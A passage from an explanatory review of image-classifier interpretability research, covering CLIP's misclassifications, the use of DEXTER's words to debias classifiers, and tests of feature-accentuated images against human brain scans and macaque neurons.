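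Comparing an adversarially trained vision transformer with a standard one produced the cartoon-like pictures described earlier. The objects in them kept their shapes, but the standard model's confidence in the pictures was zero. Several earlier studies support this result, having found by other methods that adversarially trained models rely more on shape.

The differences between a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, both with ordinary training, were more surprising. The ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while the transformer labelled them "red wine". Only the transformer labelled a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes "tabby cat", and only the ConvNeXt gave that label to a more distant view without visible eyes. Augustin and colleagues did not test these differences on photographs. A few generated pictures can't show whether the labels depended on the eyes or on something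 else that changed with the distance, such as the visible fur.

Augustin and colleagues did look for real images for CLIP, which can classify images without training on the classes. CLIP converts the image and each class name into vectors and chooses the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. The researchers searched for pictures that CLIP accepted and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet rejected. Many results matched only part of a compound name, or matched its words in the wrong combination. To find real images of the same kind, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, with short descriptions such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table".

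| Class name | Generated pictures that CLIP assigned to the class | Result of the search for real images |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | Many images confirmed the error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many images confirmed the error |
| Waffle iron | Waffles | Confirmed, but the ConvNeXt also accepted some kinds of waffle |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Only a few images fitted the pattern |

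These real images show that CLIP wasn't merely responding to an artefact of Stable Diffusion. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer produced the same errors, so they don't depend on the choice of the second classifier. But the search doesn't show how common the errors are, because the researchers were looking for pictures that fitted the pattern, and the retrieval tool uses CLIP to rank pictures by similarity to a description.

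The bridges provide a better test, because ImageNet has a class for stone arch bridges, "viaduct". The 14% of viaducts that CLIP mistook for steel arch bridges, mentioned earlier, come from the validation set. Nobody had chosen these photographs to produce the error, and people had already given them the correct label. The set has only 50 photographs per class, so 14% is seven photographs, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%. The bridge error is still the best-supported of DiG-IN's new findings. The waffle error is less serious, because ImageNet has no class for waffles. A classifier that must choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 names has no correct answer, and "waffle iron" is fairly close.

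The researchers think the errors most likely come from how CLIP's text encoder combines the words in a class name. A simple test would be to rewrite the name, for example as "a modern bridge with an arch of steel girders", and count the misclassified viaducts again. If the number did not fall, the errors would more likely come from how CLIP represents the photographs.

Some apparent errors turned out to be faults in the labels. The predictions of EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, match ImageNet's labels for 90.05% of the validation photographs. Augustin and colleagues edited some of the others towards their official labels and concluded that most of the mismatches came from wrong labels or from photographs with several objects. The edits show what a photograph would have needed to contain for the model to predict the official label. This makes a wrong label easier to spot, but anyone can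 check the label against the original photograph.

### Words that help to retrain a classifier

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's words by using them to repair biased classifiers on two standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and most of the birds appear in front of their usual habitat. A classifier can therefore do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a water bird in a forest. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond people from others, and few of the blond people are men. The usual measure of such bias is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and background or gender, such as blond men.

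The procedure has four steps:

1. DEXTER searches for one word that makes Stable Diffusion draw pictures of the class. The researchers repeat this until they have four different words, excluding those already found.
2. CLIP compares every training photograph with the average vector of each class's words.
3. If a photograph matches the words of the other class better than those of its own, it goes into the group that contradicts the bias.
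4. The researchers train a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest error instead of the average over all photographs.

The words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". A photograph labelled as a water bird therefore counts as a water bird on land if it matches "woods" and "fence" better than "sea" and "lake". None of the eight words names a bird, which is a sign that the original classifier depended on the background. The words for blond people were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

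The table compares the result with ordinary training and three other methods. One uses DRO with the true groups, which people labelled. B2T takes keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER uses a language model to propose biases from photographs the classifier is unsure about. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy, then the average accuracy.

| Method | CelebA, worst / average | Waterbirds, worst / average |
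|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% / 94.9% | 62.6% / 97.3% |
| DRO with the true groups | 90.0% / 93.3% | 89.9% / 91.5% |
| DRO with B2T | 90.4% / 93.2% | 90.7% / 92.1% |
| LADDER | 89.2% / 89.8% | 92.4% / 93.1% |
| DRO with DEXTER's words | 91.3% / 91.7% | 90.5% / 92.0% |

DEXTER's words nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy on CelebA and raised it by 28 points on Waterbirds, but lowered average accuracy by a few points. They worked about as well as the true group labels. The lead over B2T on CelebA is too small to mean much, since B2T's own results varied by 0.9 points. The paper gives the variation of DEXTER's result as 0.01. That would be implausibly small in percentage points, because one more correct answer in a group of fewer than 10,000 photographs changes the group's accuracy by more than that. The researchers may have written it as a fraction, in which case it means one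 point.

Carnemolla and colleagues mark DEXTER as the only method in their comparison that needs no data, but this is true only of its search for the words. The remaining steps use the training photographs and their class labels, as the other methods do. Someone with only the classifier could learn that it associates water birds with the sea, but couldn't repair it with this method.

The experiment shows that the words are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the classifier. DRO works if the groups reflect the imbalance in the photographs, regardless of where the words came from. Someone who had never used the classifier might guess "forest" and "sea" from the class names, and CLIP would probably sort the photographs almost as well with those words. Retraining with guessed words would show how much DEXTER contributes. A more direct test of the explanation would compare the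 original classifier's errors on the photographs that CLIP matched to "sea" with its errors on those matched to "woods".

### Showing the images to real neurons

Neuroscientists can run a stricter test because they can compare their models with real neurons. An encoding model predicts how strongly a neuron responds to an image, usually from a weighted sum of a vision network's activations. Researchers can show the animal an image that the model predicts will excite the neuron, and record whether it does.

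The first such experiments date from 2019. One used a network model of V4 to make images that controlled, though imperfectly, the activity of whole populations of recording sites, even where the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. In another, Walker, Sinz and colleagues named the cycle of recording, modelling and synthesis the "inception loop". *NEvo* (2026) uses neural responses to guide the synthesis of video instead of still images. By contrast, the experiments with generated pictures described earlier scored each picture directly by the responses of the monkey's neurons. Such a search can show what a neuron responds to most strongly, but it doesn't test an encoding model because it doesn't use one.

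Prince, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) brought accentuation to this field in *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, using human brain scans. They fitted a model to each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan. Their photographs showed people in ordinary surroundings, which moderately excite both face-selective and scene-selective parts of the brain. Accentuating the photographs for face-selective voxels emphasised the people, and accentuating them for scene-selective voxels emphasised the surroundings.

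In the 2024 study of human scans mentioned earlier, Prince and colleagues fitted models for two people from 500 photographs each, using AlexNet activations. They averaged the weights over the voxels of a brain area to get one direction. In a photograph of several people in a room, accentuation towards FFA, a face area, exaggerated the faces and hardly changed the background. Accentuation towards PPA, a scene area, erased the people and emphasised walls and other straight-edged shapes. The researchers then altered 50 photographs to raise or lower the first person's predicted response, and the second person's model predicted changes in the same directions.

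They also tried to separate PPA from a second scene area, RSC, by accentuating along the difference between the two areas' directions. The predicted responses moved apart only slightly, which is unsurprising because the directions were so similar (r = 0.92 in the first participant). If we treat r as the cosine of the angle between two directions of equal length, a step along their difference raises the first response by only √((1 − r)/2) = 0.2 times as much as an equal step along the first direction would, and lowers the second response by the same amount.

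Prince and colleagues did not scan the participants again with the new images, and they describe the images as a hypothesis still to be tested. They say a failed test would strongly refute the encoding model. They call the agreement between the two participants "relatively unsurprising" because the two participants' face areas have correlated directions.

### Prediction and control in monkeys

Prince and colleagues ran that test in macaques, recording from face-selective patches of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They fitted the two encoding models compared earlier, one built on a standard ResNet-50 and one on an adversarially trained version, to responses to 800 photographs. They chose the five most reliable recording sites. The two models performed about equally well on the usual measure, predicting responses to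 new photographs.

For each site and model, the researchers made a series of 11 versions of each of ten photographs, as described in the section on accentuation, and showed them to the monkey the next day. They then correlated the predicted and recorded responses within each series. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the five sites.

| | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
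|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The adversarially trained model controlled the neurons much better in both animals. With only five sites per monkey, the exact values are uncertain, but the gap in each animal is at least about four standard errors if we treat the sites as independent. The correlation measures whether responses rise in step with the predictions, but ignores how much they rise. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with recorded responses of 12, 14 and 16, although the responses changed by only a fifth of the predicted amount. An average correlation of 0.855 is therefore good evidence that the model predicted the direction of change correctly, but doesn't show that it could set a neuron to a chosen level.

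The researchers also made "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. DiG-IN similarly searches for disagreement between classifiers, but here the neuron's recorded response shows which model is right. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of such experiments by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, who argue that researchers learn most by testing models where the models disagree most.

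Wang's ten-model comparison supports the result with recordings from five macaques, in IT and two earlier areas, V3 and V4. All the models except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently produced images that changed the neurons' activity as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The finding therefore holds for more than one network and more than one brain area. The two macaque studies come from overlapping teams, but *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a contrast in the same direction between robust and standard models of brain scans.

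The adversarially trained models' accentuations moved the neurons as predicted, which partly answers the earlier question of whether the shapes in these images reflect anything more than an easier search. But this doesn't show that the networks process images as primates do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which cites the full macaque study (a preprint of August 2026), argues that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories.

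### Why a good predictor can fail to control a neuron

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises three results of the larger project. Models that predicted neurons' responses well could not always control those responses with the images they generated. The models that failed tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns, which had less effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would drive the neurons.

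Their explanation is that photographs vary a lot in some respects and hardly at all in others. The predicted response to a photograph x depends on the weighted sum w · x, so an error in the weight for something that hardly varies has little effect on the prediction. But synthesis moves the image along w, so the same error can ruin the synthesized image.

An invented example with two image properties shows how. Among photographs, a broad pattern varies with a standard deviation of 10 and a fine pattern with one of 0.1. The neuron responds only to the broad pattern, so the true weights are (1, 0). We fit the weights by ordinary regression to 900 photographs, and the neuron's responses contain random noise with a standard deviation of 9. The typical error of each weight is the noise divided by √900 times the property's standard deviation, which gives

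- 9/(30 × 10) = 0.03 for the broad pattern;
- 9/(30 × 0.1) = 3 for the fine pattern.

Suppose we obtain the weights (1, 3). On photographs, this model's predictions correlate at more than 0.999 with those of a model with the true weights, because the fine pattern is almost constant. Now suppose each model changes an image by one unit in the direction of its own weights. The accurate model correctly predicts a rise of 1. The flawed model mostly changes the fine pattern and predicts a rise of √10 ≈ 3.2, but the actual rise is 0.32. Yet it correctly predicts a rise of 1 for the accurate model's image. The example reproduces all three results but exaggerates the problem, because Wang's experiments used ridge regression, which reduces such errors by penalising large weights.

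According to the theory, an image can fail even when the network's features are good. Prince and colleagues were right that a failure refutes the encoding model, but that model consists of a network and fitted weights, and in the example only the weights are wrong. Fitting the same network on more photographs is one way to find out which is at fault. In the example, four times as many photographs would halve the error in the second weight to about 1.5 and increase the neuron's actual rise from 0.32 to 0.55, while the prediction score would hardly change. If more data didn't improve control of a real neuron, the network's features would be the more likely cause of the failure.
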